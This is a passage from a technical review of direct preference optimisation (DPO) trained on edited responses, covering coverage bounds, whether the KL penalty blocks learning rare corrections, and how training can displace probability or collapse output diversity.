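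With sampling, training took four to five hours instead of one to two for summaries, and 18 hours instead of three for chat. HyPO also still did worse than PPO on summaries. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better, which would fit the results of Lin and colleagues.

Another option, which takes less compute, is to generate one extra response per prompt before training. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) makes the same criticism of DPO, that it learns only from the two stored responses, even when a teacher model produced them. Its method also uses the reference policy's greedy response, generated by taking the most likely token at every step, and penalises the trained policy's likelihood of producing it. This constrains one more response, but it pushes the model away from its old default answer and does not replace a penalty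 on whatever the model drifts towards.

### Collecting new responses

Fresh samples are more informative if someone also compares them. In on-policy DPO, the current model writes pairs of responses, a person or a reward model labels them, and a DPO update produces the model for the next round. Kim, Yun and colleagues explain why this can work so much better than one large batch from the starting model. The first batch only has to bring the policy somewhat closer to the target. The improved policy produces the relevant responses more often, so each new batch has better coverage and leads to a more accurate update.

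Their proof covers policies that are a softmax of a linear function of known features, with preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Let C be the worst coverage of the target by any policy within the permitted distance R, where coverage now compares how much the features vary under the two policies. To bring the parameters within ε of the target, the two approaches need roughly

$$n_{\text{offline}}\gtrsim\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{on-policy}}\approx\max\Big(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big)$$

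comparisons. With R = 7, C can be about e^7, or 1,100. For ε = 0.01, offline learning then needs around 11 million comparisons and on-policy learning around half a million, ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors. High precision remains expensive, but poor coverage no longer multiplies its cost.

Each on-policy batch still needs at least about C comparisons, because the starting model must produce some useful responses before it can improve. Adding outside text can remove this requirement. Kim, Yun and colleagues prove that if half of the samples come from a fixed distribution designed to reveal as much as possible about every feature, two rounds are enough and the required number of comparisons no longer depends on coverage.

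This result gives some support to mixing edits with fresh samples, since an editor can supply text that the model would take a very long time to find. It does not show that edits are the ideal outside text, because the theorem's fixed distribution includes the most informative responses, good or bad, while an editor tries to write only good ones.

In the experiments, a reward model labelled pairs of responses written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Three passes over the first batch raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.0% to 41.3%. Three rounds with new responses each time raised it to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4%. On TL;DR, repeated training on the first batch stopped helping after one pass and then made the model worse, while new batches continued to improve it. The stale data came from the model's own starting version, so the experiments measure the benefit of refreshing data but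 don't test how edited responses would compare.

### Staying where the data are

Huang and colleagues accept a fixed data set and make the method more cautious instead. They argue that the KL penalty grows too slowly with the probability ratio to prevent a policy from exploiting errors about rare responses. Their method, χPO, makes one main change to the DPO loss. Where DPO uses the logarithm of the ratio z = π/π_ref, χPO uses

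$$\phi(z)=z+\log z$$

The added z corresponds to a χ² divergence penalty, which restricts large ratios much more than the KL penalty does. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to about e^10, or 22,000, times as likely as before. Under the combined penalty, the limit is on the order of 11 times.

An example with four responses shows the benefit. The reference policy gives a safe response a probability of 0.5, an excellent one 0.05, a bad one 0.05 and another bad one 0.4. The true rewards are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. A small data set may contain neither of the two rare responses, so training may mistake the bad one for the excellent one. With that mistake and β = 0.1, DPO gives the rare bad response a probability of 94%, while χPO gives it 26% and keeps 72% on the safe response. A larger β would make DPO more conservative too, but Huang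 and colleagues prove, with a more elaborate example, that no choice of β gives DPO a comparable guarantee.

With a suitable β, χPO's shortfall in expected reward relative to a policy π is at most of order √(C^π/n), where n is the number of pairs, ignoring factors that depend on the range of rewards and the number of candidate policies. The bound depends only on the coverage of π, so poorly covered alternatives can no longer ruin the result. The χPO paper also proves that adding an imitation loss to DPO does not generally give this guarantee. That loss imitates the reference policy's responses, so the proof does not contradict the good results Misra and colleagues obtained by imitating edits.

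This caution limits what χPO can guarantee for edited data. The guarantee again assumes that π_ref wrote the pairs, and C^π becomes extremely large for a policy that often writes text π_ref almost never produces. χPO is guaranteed to match good policies that stay close to the model's existing answers, but a project usually pays editors for answers the model would not have given.

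## Whether the KL penalty stops a model from learning an edit

In their work on hallucinations in image descriptions, Yang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty in ordinary DPO prevents a model from ever learning a correction it would almost never have written itself. *P²-DPO* repeats the argument. If the argument were right, editors would be wasting their time writing such corrections for DPO training.

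### The argument

Yang and colleagues reason as follows:

1. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is also the best policy under the KL-regularised objective.
2. The reference policy gives the edited response a probability close to zero.
3. If the trained policy gave this response a probability above zero, the reverse KL would go to infinity.
4. The trained policy can therefore never learn the response, and its support must lie within the reference policy's support.
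5. The gradient shows how learning fails. DPO multiplies each pair's update by a weight, σ(−β × margin), which starts at one half. A single update makes the edit's implicit reward very large, so the weight drops towards zero while the edit is still too unlikely for the model to sample it.

*P²-DPO* makes the stronger claim that as the edit's reference probability approaches zero, its implicit reward goes to infinity and the pair's weight in the gradient falls to zero.

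DPO and the KL-penalized objective have the same optimum under the conditions given earlier, and many edits have tiny reference probabilities. The argument's first error is to treat the KL divergence as infinite.

### The divergence is finite

Suppose the reference policy makes an edit with probability s and the trained policy makes it with probability p. If nothing else about the responses changes, the reverse KL is

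$$p\log\frac{p}{s}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-s}$$

For a fixed p, the KL divergence grows without limit as s approaches zero, but only logarithmically, and a softmax never outputs exactly zero. In the running example, the five rare tokens have a total surprisal of 57.6 nats, so s is 10^−25. A policy that makes the edit 1% of the time has a KL of only 0.52 nats, although its probability of making the edit has risen by a factor of 10^23. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.05. Yang and colleagues state that even a small positive probability for such text makes the divergence substantially large, but it stays small in this example.

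Making the edit half the time requires a KL divergence of 28.1 nats from the reference policy, and making it every time requires 57.6. These divergences are large, but trained models do move that far. The DPO models that Song and colleagues trained on Reddit summaries ended 45 and 69 nats from their reference policies.

*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) gives a more careful version of the argument, in which the divergence is "in practice, arbitrarily large". Even this is too strong for any particular edit, because the divergence needed to learn an edit is at most the edit's surprisal.

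### No KL term in the loss

The DPO loss does not contain the average that defines a KL divergence. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) points out that the constraint appears in the loss only as an offset for each pair, the difference between the two responses' reference log probabilities. The gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

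where m is the margin. The reference policy affects only m, so it changes how hard the loss pushes but never the direction. Every update on the pair tries to make the edit more likely relative to the original, however improbable the edit was at the start.

PPO is more prone to this problem than DPO, although Yang and colleagues say that it arises only with DPO, because PPO samples its responses from the policy it is training. That sampling means PPO would practically never produce an edit with a probability of 10^−25, so it would never earn a reward for one, whereas DPO receives the edit as data. PPO also applies an explicit KL penalty to its samples.

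### The weight before and after the first update

Before training, the trained policy and the reference policy are identical, so all log-ratios are zero, even for an edit with a probability of 10^−25. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) includes this in its derivation of the DPO gradient, where every pair starts with a margin of zero and a weight of one half, and the weight then falls continuously as the margin grows. The claim in *P²-DPO* comes from letting the denominator of the ratio shrink to zero while holding the numerator fixed, but the two are equal at the start of training, so they can only shrink together.

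Yang and colleagues give the correct starting weight, but their argument requires one update to remove nearly all of it. At β = 0.1, the weight falls to 0.01 only when the margin reaches 46 nats, meaning the edit has become 10^20 times more likely relative to the original. One step at their learning rate, which was at most one millionth, is very unlikely to produce a change that large.

The log-ratio of a surprising edit can grow quickly, because rare tokens gain log probability faster than common ones. Raising a token's logit by a small amount raises its log probability by 1 − p times that amount, where p is the token's probability. The factor is almost 1 for a token with a probability of 0.00001 and only 0.26 for one with a probability of 0.74. DPO's weight on the example does fade as the log-ratio grows, but only because the model is learning the edit.

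### The KL price of an edit

A finite penalty can still be too high to be worth paying. In their paper on when DPO and reinforcement learning are equivalent, Yang and colleagues (a different group) write the optimal log-odds of two responses as the reference log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, express the same relation through α, the proportion of raters who prefer y_w:

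$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The optimal policy makes an edit half the time when the edit's reward advantage offsets the reference policy's odds against it. If the reference policy makes the edit with probability s, this advantage is β log((1 − s)/s), or roughly β times the edit's surprisal. For the five rare tokens, it is 0.1 × 57.6 = 5.76, which corresponds to preferring the edit 99.7% of the time. The optimal policy then gains an average reward of 2.88 and incurs a KL penalty of 2.81.

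The other edits from the earlier comparison are much cheaper.

| Edit | Reference probability | KL at even odds (nats) | Reward advantage needed | Preference needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One likely digit | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 52% |
| New style, used in one answer in 50 | 0.02 | 1.3 | 0.39 | 60% |
| New style, used in one answer in a billion | 10^−9 | 9.7 | 2.07 | 89% |
| Five rare tokens | 10^−25 | 28.1 | 5.76 | 99.7% |

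For the five-token edit, a small change in rater preference near the required level greatly changes how often the optimal policy makes the edit. If 99.3% of raters prefer the edit, the policy makes it in about one in 3,000 responses. If 99.9% prefer it, the policy leaves it out of only about one in 100,000. Agreement this strong is plausible when the edit corrects a wrong dose in a medical answer, but not when it is a matter of taste.

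The strength of preference required also depends heavily on β. At β = 0.01, a 64% preference would be enough for even odds, while at β = 0.5, no more than about one rater in three trillion could disagree. A developer who wants the model to learn surprising corrections can therefore lower β, but this also weakens the penalty on everything else.

### Where training slows down

The argument is right only about the gradient's weight, which does fade. For a surprising edit, most of the fading happens while the model still rarely makes the edit. The table shows this for the five-token edit at β = 0.1, assuming that all alternatives to the edit keep their relative probabilities.

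| Margin (nats) | Probability of making the edit | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^−25 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 5 × 10^−17 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 2 × 10^−8 | 0.018 |
| 50 | 0.0005 | 0.007 |
| 57.6 | 0.5 | 0.003 |

At a margin of 40 nats, the loss on this pair has fallen from 0.693 to 0.018 and the implicit reward ranks the two responses correctly. Someone who watched only these two measures would think the model had learned the correction, but the model would still make it in only about two of every hundred million responses.

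If each update raises the margin in proportion to the weight, the number of updates needed to reach a margin m is proportional to m + (e^(βm) − 1)/β. Reaching even odds takes about 28 times as many updates as it would if the weight stayed at one half, and the first half of the distance takes only 6% of those updates. The model keeps learning the edit, but a normal run would probably end long before it made the edit often. Optimisers such as AdamW, which *P²-DPO* uses, partly compensate for this slowdown by enlarging updates when gradients have recently been small across the whole data set.

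Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this fading "premature satisfaction". In their example, β is 1, the reference policy favours the rejected response by 3 nats and the trained policy favours it by 1 nat. The margin is 2, so the weight has fallen to 0.12 even though the trained policy still ranks the rejected response higher. A better reference policy helps only a little. Yuan and colleagues measured three versions of Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, and even the one with extra preference training gave the rejected response the higher probability in about 45% of pairs.

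Whether the push fades too early depends on how strong the preference is. Averaged over raters, the push on a pair is proportional to α − σ(βm), where α is the real win rate and σ(βm) is the win rate implied by the margin m, so it disappears when the two match. If 99% of people prefer the five-token edit, the optimum of the KL-regularised objective is a margin of 46 nats, and the push should end there, with the model making the edit once in 110,000 responses. If the edit always wins, the objective has no finite optimum, and the fading weight only hinders learning.

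Chen and colleagues provide evidence that the obstacle also matters for ordinary preference data. They calculated how often a perfectly optimised policy would give the preferred response the higher probability, and compared this with real models. On one data set, the ideal figure for Zephyr-7B-DPO, an open chat model trained with DPO, was between 90% and 100% depending on β, with a median of 99%, but the real figure was 42%. Their own DPO runs rarely corrected pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. For most of these pairs, the KL penalty would have allowed the correction, but training did not produce it.

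Yuan and colleagues' remedy is a small change to the loss that treats the reference policy as neutral when it favours the rejected response. (Their method, HyPO, is unrelated to Song and colleagues' method of the same name.) For the five-token edit, the weight would start at 0.996 and stay above one half until the edit was as likely as the original. They report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO.

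The change also removes the penalty for edits that are unlikely under the reference policy, so a slight majority preference would be enough to favor an edit, however unlikely it was. If only 57% of people prefer the five-token edit, the best policy under the modified loss at β = 0.1 would make the edited response 17 times as likely as the original, even though its KL divergence from the reference policy would exceed 50 nats.

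### How DPO can also leave the reference policy's support

Yang and colleagues argue that DPO can't leave the reference policy's support, but Xu and colleagues give a counterexample in which a DPO solution assigns 90% of the probability to a response the reference policy never produces. The two claims concern different responses. The edit is in the data, so the loss pushes its probability up relative to the original's, whereas the probability of the counterexample's response doesn't enter the loss because that response isn't in the data.

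Xu and colleagues prove that every policy obtainable by fitting a reward model and then optimising the KL-regularised objective minimises the DPO loss, but some policies that minimise the DPO loss cannot be obtained that way. This result also contradicts the idea that the KL penalty is a special obstacle for DPO.

*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) disputes the counterexample. It proves that if a response has zero probability under the reference model and does not appear in the data, it still has zero probability after DPO training. Both results can hold, because Xu and colleagues describe all the policies with the lowest loss, whereas this proof covers only the policies that training reaches. In a softmax, a probability of exactly zero requires a logit of minus infinity, which no number of finite updates can raise. Real language models give every response a nonzero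 probability, so the proof does not apply to them.

DPO can fail to teach a rare edit, and can drift towards text nobody chose, because the model can increase the margin just by making the original less likely. If the original's log probability falls by 46 nats and the edit's stays the same, the weight drops to 0.01, yet the model is no more likely to write the edit. The probability that the original loses can go to responses outside the data.

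*Rethinking DPO* (2025) proposes to block this shortcut by replacing the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of its probabilities under the trained and reference policies. If the mixture is half and half, making the original less likely can add at most 0.69 nats to the margin, and any further increase has to come from making the edit more likely.

### Fine-tuning on the edits first

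Yang and colleagues' remedy, On-Policy Alignment (OPA), fine-tunes the model on the corrections before running DPO. They tested it on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about images. The model first answered 4,800 prompts. GPT-4V then checked each answer sentence by sentence against the image and an existing good answer, and made the smallest revisions it could. In one description of a living room, it replaced a potted plant with a vase of flowers and added the Christmas tree the model had missed. GPT-4V also introduced some errors.

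Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model for two passes on both the revised answers and the existing good ones. They used the result as the starting point and reference policy for four passes of DPO at β = 0.1, with the model's original answers as the rejected responses. Their full method, OPA-DPO, adds two terms to the DPO loss. One trains the model to assign a good answer a lower probability when 30% of the image's pixels are masked, and the other discourages the probability of the preferred responses from falling.

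The OPA-DPO paper tested its theory by measuring the average log probability per token of 200 heavily revised responses under each model. DPO without the fine-tuning stage hardly changed the distribution of these averages, while OPA-DPO, which includes that stage, clearly shifted it upward.

They also measured how far the models' next-token predictions had moved on the same 200 texts. This movement on the edits is different from the KL in the objective.

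| Comparison | 7B model (nats per token) | 13B model (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only, from the original model | 0.039 | 0.044 |
| Fine-tuning only, from the original model | 0.276 | 0.174 |
| OPA-DPO, from the original model | 0.371 | 0.261 |
| OPA-DPO, from the fine-tuned model | 0.025 | 0.036 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the KL constraint prevents plain DPO from reaching the corrections. The last row makes this hard to believe. After fine-tuning, the corrections were much more likely under the new reference policy, so by their argument DPO should have been able to move the model further, but it moved the model slightly less than it had when starting from the original model.

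Their explanation of the gradient doesn't fit the measurements either. If the implicit rewards of the edits had risen enough to reduce the gradient to near zero, the log probabilities of the edits would have risen visibly, but they hardly changed. Either the margin grew mainly because the rejected original answers became less likely, or DPO simply made small changes in this set-up. DPO's learning rate was a twentieth of the one for fine-tuning, although it ran for about eight times as many updates. The log probabilities of the rejected answers would help to decide between these explanations.

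The practical results are much better than the theory suggests. The table shows the 7B model's scores on AMBER, a test with 1,004 images. The hallucination rate is the share of descriptions that mention something not in the image, and coverage is the share of an image's listed objects that its description mentions.

| Training | Hallucination rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 51.6% |
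| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 52.8% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 48.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6% | 47.9% |

When the model was fine-tuned before DPO, its hallucination rate after DPO was 11.6% instead of 22.6%. For the 13B model, the rate was 12.8% instead of 27.5%. The gains were similar with half the data. Larger data sets hardly improved the model after fine-tuning alone but greatly improved OPA-DPO, so the DPO stage was clearly learning from the corrections.

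But DPO alone had already removed a third of the 7B model's hallucinations, about as much as fine-tuning did, without making the corrected texts noticeably more likely. A model can benefit from a correction by avoiding the original error, even if it never learns to write the editor's version. This result is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' conclusion that effective learning is nearly impossible. So is the HSA-DPO result in their comparison with other methods. They classify HSA-DPO as training on off-policy corrections, yet it reached a hallucination rate of 13.4% with the 13B model, compared with 12.8% for OPA-DPO.

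The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of making the edits on-policy, because the fine-tuning stage added training time and taught the model to imitate the existing good answers as well as the corrections. A useful control would fine-tune on the good answers alone and then run the same DPO stage on the edits.

### Moving the reference policy

Fine-tuning first changes the model from which DPO measures distance, but a model that makes the edit is still just as far from the original. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of each of the five rare tokens from 0.00001 to 0.05. Their total surprisal is then 15 nats, and at β = 0.1 an 82% preference for the edit is enough for DPO's optimal policy to make it half the time. The gradient weight at that point is 0.18, compared with 0.003 without fine-tuning, so DPO can finish training the model to make the edit. That policy is still 28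 nats from the original model.

The measurements on LLaVA show the same thing. With fine-tuning first, the 7B model's distance from the original on the revised texts rose from 0.039 to 0.371 nats per token, and most of this movement happened during fine-tuning, which had no KL penalty. If a developer uses the penalty to preserve the original model's abilities, those abilities then depend on the quality of the fine-tuning data.

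In this experiment the side effects were modest. Coverage fell from 51.6% to 47.9%. The loss came from the DPO stage, since fine-tuning alone had raised coverage slightly. Yang and colleagues describe the final model as somewhat conservative. Its description of a woman talking on the phone was correct but left out the room, and its description of a man looking at his phone left out the phone. On yes-or-no questions about objects in images, it answered yes less often, and its accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%. Its score on a general helpfulness test was almost unchanged, at 83.2 compared with 83.0.

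The two extra loss terms were also important for stability. With the full method, 0.6% of the 7B model's descriptions fell into repetition. This rose to 6.7% without the term that protects preferred responses, and to 15.7% without the masked-image term.

Fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses before DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues advised, is an established practice. It makes the model more likely to produce the edits, but Chen and colleagues found that it barely improves the model's ability to rank preferred responses above rejected ones. This is unsurprising because the model never sees the rejected responses during fine-tuning, so DPO still has to teach the ranking.

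*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* updates the reference policy between stages of training. Each update resets the margin to zero and the weight to one half. Three stages of 20 nats each would take the five-token edit past even odds without the weight falling below 0.12. The penalty then limits how far the model moves in each stage, but not its total distance from the original model.

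### Pairs the model generates itself

*P²-DPO* uses the model itself, again LLaVA-1.5-7B, to produce both responses in each pair, with no outside corrections. The researchers change the image to make one response better than the other. For one kind of pair, they use the model's attention to find the part of the image that matters for the question. The model produces the preferred response when it sees the full image plus an enlarged view of that part, and the rejected response when that part is partly erased.

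For the other kind, they add noise to the image to obtain the rejected response. The preferred response comes from the clean image, with a sampling method that favours tokens the clean image makes more likely than the noisy one does. A filter then removes unusual text and pairs in which the model strongly favours either response, leaving 5,446 of 5,733 pairs.

*P²-DPO* calls these pairs on-policy by definition. As with self-revised answers, this isn't strictly true, because the model wrote each preferred response with help it won't have in use. The pairs do fit the model better than human edits do. On a score where negative values mark a gap between the data and the model, human edits from RLHF-V averaged −58.5, and the two kinds of self-generated pairs averaged 12.4 and 45.6. But 44% of the pairs made with noisy images had negative scores.

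On AMBER, the hallucination rate was 36.4% before training, 34.5% after DPO on the human edits and 26.7% after *P²-DPO*. *P²-DPO* adds a loss that rewards the model for relying on the important part of the image. Without that loss, training on the self-generated pairs gave 33.1%, hardly better than training on the human edits. In the same comparison, V-DPO, which trains on the human edits with a different vision-guided loss, reached 27.3%. On AMBER, then, the choice of loss explains most of the advantage that *P²-DPO* attributes to on-policy data. On HallusionBench, a harder test of visual reasoning, *P²-DPO* scored clearly higher than V-DPO, with 26.4% of questions correct compared with 17.4%.

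## How training on edits can collapse the output distribution

DPO can widen the margin on an edited pair just by making the original less likely, and the lost probability may go to text other than the edit. Researchers use the word "collapse" for several bad outcomes of this, which have different causes and require different methods to detect.

### Four kinds of collapse

Likelihood displacement occurs when the probability of preferred responses falls while the loss improves. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call displacement benign if the probability shifts to responses as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it shifts to much worse ones. Researchers can detect displacement using stored text, without generating new responses.

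A policy can also concentrate on the output that was already most likely. The top-ranked token at each position then gains probability, and nearly all the others lose it. The resulting loss of diversity is visible only across samples. For example, twenty answers to the same question may each be good but come out nearly identical. Repetition, by contrast, is a fault within a single text, like the loops that Misra and colleagues had to cut off in their user-edit experiments.

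Any of these can occur without the others. For example, a model may become less likely to produce the exact stored wording but more likely to produce equally good paraphrases. The literature doesn't always distinguish the terms. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats displacement and concentration on the most likely output as two names for the same effect, while *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) uses "displacement" only for cases where the probabilities of both responses go to zero.

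"Model collapse" usually means the decline of models over several generations, each trained on text that the previous one produced, so a single DPO run on corrected answers is not an example of it.

### One edit, three wordings

This example covers only the place in the earlier 200-token answer where the editor put in five rare tokens. Before training, the model uses the original wording there with probability 0.6, the edited wording with probability e^−57.6 (about 10^−25), and some other wording the rest of the time. Suppose training adjusts a separate logit for each of these three outcomes, and β is 0.1.

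Making the edit more likely raises its logit and lowers every logit in proportion to its probability. Making the original less likely has the opposite side effect. DPO does both with equal strength, so the side effects cancel:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_k}\big[\log\pi(y_w)-\log\pi(y_l)\big]=\mathbf{1}[k=y_w]-\mathbf{1}[k=y_l]$$

Here **1**[·] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Each update raises the edit's logit, lowers the original's by the same amount and does not change the third. At a margin of 57.6 nats, each of the first two has moved by 28.8.

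| Wording | Before training | After DPO, margin 57.6 | After fine-tuning on the edit to even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 5 × 10^−13 | 0.25 |
| Edited | 10^−25 | 8 × 10^−13 | 0.5 |
| Any other | 0.4 | almost 1 | 0.25 |

The DPO loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.003, and the edit is now more likely than the original. But the model produces each of them less than once in a trillion answers, and the rest of its answers are ones that nobody compared with the edit or the original. The earlier calculation gave even odds at the same margin because it treated the relative probabilities of the original and the other alternatives as fixed.

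The edit has become 8 trillion times more likely, so this isn't likelihood displacement as Razin and colleagues define it. The result isn't necessarily bad either. The "other" wordings include paraphrases of the correction as well as new mistakes, and if each has its own logit, each becomes 2.5 times as likely. The model has stopped making its old error and now writes whatever it would have written otherwise.

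With further DPO training, the model would eventually learn the edit. The edit becomes as likely as the other wordings at a margin of about 113 nats, but reaching that margin takes about 260 times as many updates because the pair's gradient weight keeps shrinking.

Supervised fine-tuning on the edit does much better in this example. It raises the edit's logit and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities, so the logit of the most likely alternative falls fastest. The gradient on the edit's logit stays near its maximum until the edit is likely. With enough training, this also concentrates all the probability on one text, but it is a text somebody chose.

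In a real network, different wordings share parameters, so training on one also changes the probability of others. Kim and colleagues observed this spillover from a preferred response to similar ones, which helps if the paraphrases are good. In an edited pair, however, the edit and the original differ only slightly. Raising the edit's probability therefore also raises the original's, and lowering the original's also lowers the edit's. Kim and colleagues suspect that this kind of spillover contributes to displacement in larger data sets.

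### Pushing probability to the likeliest output

The side effects cancelled in the example because both wordings followed the same context. In an edited pair, the tokens of the two responses have the same context up to and including the first changed token. After that, their contexts differ, and the push against a token of the original can act without a matching push the other way.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analysed what such a push does by itself and named the result the squeezing effect. Lowering the log probability of one token raises the logit of every other token in proportion to its current probability. Here is one step of size 2 against a token that is already rare:

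| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest | 0.70 | 0.874 |
| Alternative | 0.20 | 0.092 |
| Rarer alternative | 0.09 | 0.033 |
| Rejected | 0.01 | 0.0004 |

The most likely token gained 17 percentage points, although the rejected token started with a probability of only 1%. Nearly all of the gain came from two alternatives that nobody had rejected. Ren and Sutherland prove for a simple softmax model that the most likely output other than the rejected one always gains probability. They also find that this squeezing effect is usually worse when the rejected output was unlikely to begin with. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the same rule to reinforcement learning, where it can reduce diversity by taking probability away from less common but valid lines of reasoning.

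Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in language models by running DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of two public data sets. They used Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, so the findings are for small models that are now old. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log probabilities of many kinds of text, including the stored responses, rephrasings of them and unrelated sentences. All of these became less likely during DPO. Only the model's most likely token at each position gained probability, with the total log probability of these tokens rising from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data.

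They suggest that this growing peak explains why models repeat phrases after preference training. The measurement doesn't test that directly, because at every position the model predicts the next token from the preferred response up to that point instead of from text it wrote itself.

Edited pairs should cause less squeezing at first. In Ren and Sutherland's data, other models or people wrote both responses, so the rejected one often started out improbable. In an editing project, the rejected response starts out likely because the model generated it. The risk of squeezing grows later, once DPO has made that response improbable and keeps lowering its probability.

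One proposed remedy is to fine-tune on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected responses are already likely when DPO lowers their probability. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat the baseline's in 69% of comparisons with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. With edits, the original response is already likely, so the extra fine-tuning would mostly teach the model the corrections.

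### Pairs that are almost identical

A lightly corrected response shares most of its tokens with the original. Pal and colleagues (2024) argued in *Smaug* that such pairs cause problems for DPO. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) summarises their finding that accuracy can fall when the edit distance between the two responses is small.

The reason lies in the shared tokens after the change. Let p_w be the probability of such a token in the preferred response and p_l its probability in the rejected one. DPO pushes the token's logit up by 1 − p_w in one context and down by 1 − p_l in the other. If the network represents the two contexts almost identically, the net push is

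$$(1-p_w)-(1-p_l)=p_l-p_w$$

In the answer about Paris restaurants, suppose the 3 in the second item has probability 0.9 after the corrected count and 0.6 after the wrong one. The net push on it is −0.3, so DPO makes a correct token less likely because the correction made it easier to predict. Each push is small, but a long response can have hundreds of shared tokens and only one or two changed ones.

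Razin and colleagues found that displacement can happen even when each response is a single token. They trained three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one prompt at a time, with one preferred token and one rejected token, and averaged each case over ten prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes".

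Their explanation uses the vector W_z that a model stores for each output token z. During training on a single pair of tokens, the log probability of any third token changes in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\;W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle$$

plus a term that is the same for all tokens. "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, and subtracting one vector from the other removes much of it. What remains may point towards "Yes". Corrected numbers could have a similar problem. If a model's vectors for the digits lay on a line in order of size, the direction from 2 to 3 would also point towards 4 and 5, and training would raise those faster than 3.

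For longer responses, Razin and colleagues propose the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w be the sum of the model's internal vectors over all positions of the preferred response, and H_l the same for the rejected one. The score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2$$

and a higher score predicts more displacement. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the score's range in UltraFeedback, and the ranking by score matched the ranking by displacement perfectly. Edit distance did not predict displacement in the same test. For nearly all levels of edit distance, the preferred responses became more likely. This counts against the simple rule that a small edit distance is dangerous, although UltraFeedback consists mainly of separately written answers, so it is a weak test of deliberate corrections.

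If an edit changes a few tokens and keeps the length, H_w and H_l are nearly equal and the formula gives a score close to zero, so the preferred response gets almost none of the upward push that a more distinct one would get. Length also affects the score, because the internal vectors of current models mostly point in similar directions. If they were all the same unit vector, cutting a 200-token answer to 160 tokens would give a score of +6,400, and extending it to 240 tokens would give −9,600. By this measure, deleting false sentences is riskier than adding missing facts.

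In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin and colleagues had two chat models each write two answers to unsafe prompts, then used DPO to train the models to refuse. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were already refusals, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal over another. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop.

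These harmful pairs were on-policy, since the models had written both responses. When Razin and colleagues trained instead on human-labelled answers from a range of other models, the preferred responses became more likely and the models kept their refusals. So off-policy text is neither necessary nor sufficient for catastrophic displacement, and the similarity between the two responses mattered more.

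There is also an argument for similar pairs: *DCRM* (2025) hypothesises that DPO learns best when the differences that matter make up a large share of all the differences between the responses. A careful correction produces such a pair. An edited pair can therefore show clearly what was wrong, but its shared tokens can still make the model's update weak or misdirected.

### Supporting the preferred response

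The most direct remedy adds a fine-tuning term, −α log π(y_w | x), to the DPO loss. This term keeps raising the probability of the preferred response after DPO's gradient has shrunk. In the three-wording example, it would move the edit towards even odds, as fine-tuning does. Razin and colleagues found that such a term also prevented the fall in refusals, though filtering the data raised the refusal rate further.

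The weight α is hard to choose. *Rethinking DPO* calculates that with α = 1 and β = 0.1, the added term pushes up the probability of the preferred response at least ten times as strongly as DPO does. In a test with a small Qwen model and 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, the combined loss pushed the probability of the preferred responses towards 100% and moved the model far from the reference policy.

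Pal and colleagues' DPO-Positive (DPOP) intervenes only when the preferred response falls below its starting probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[h(y_w)-h(y_l)-\lambda\max(0,\,-h(y_w))\big]\Big)$$

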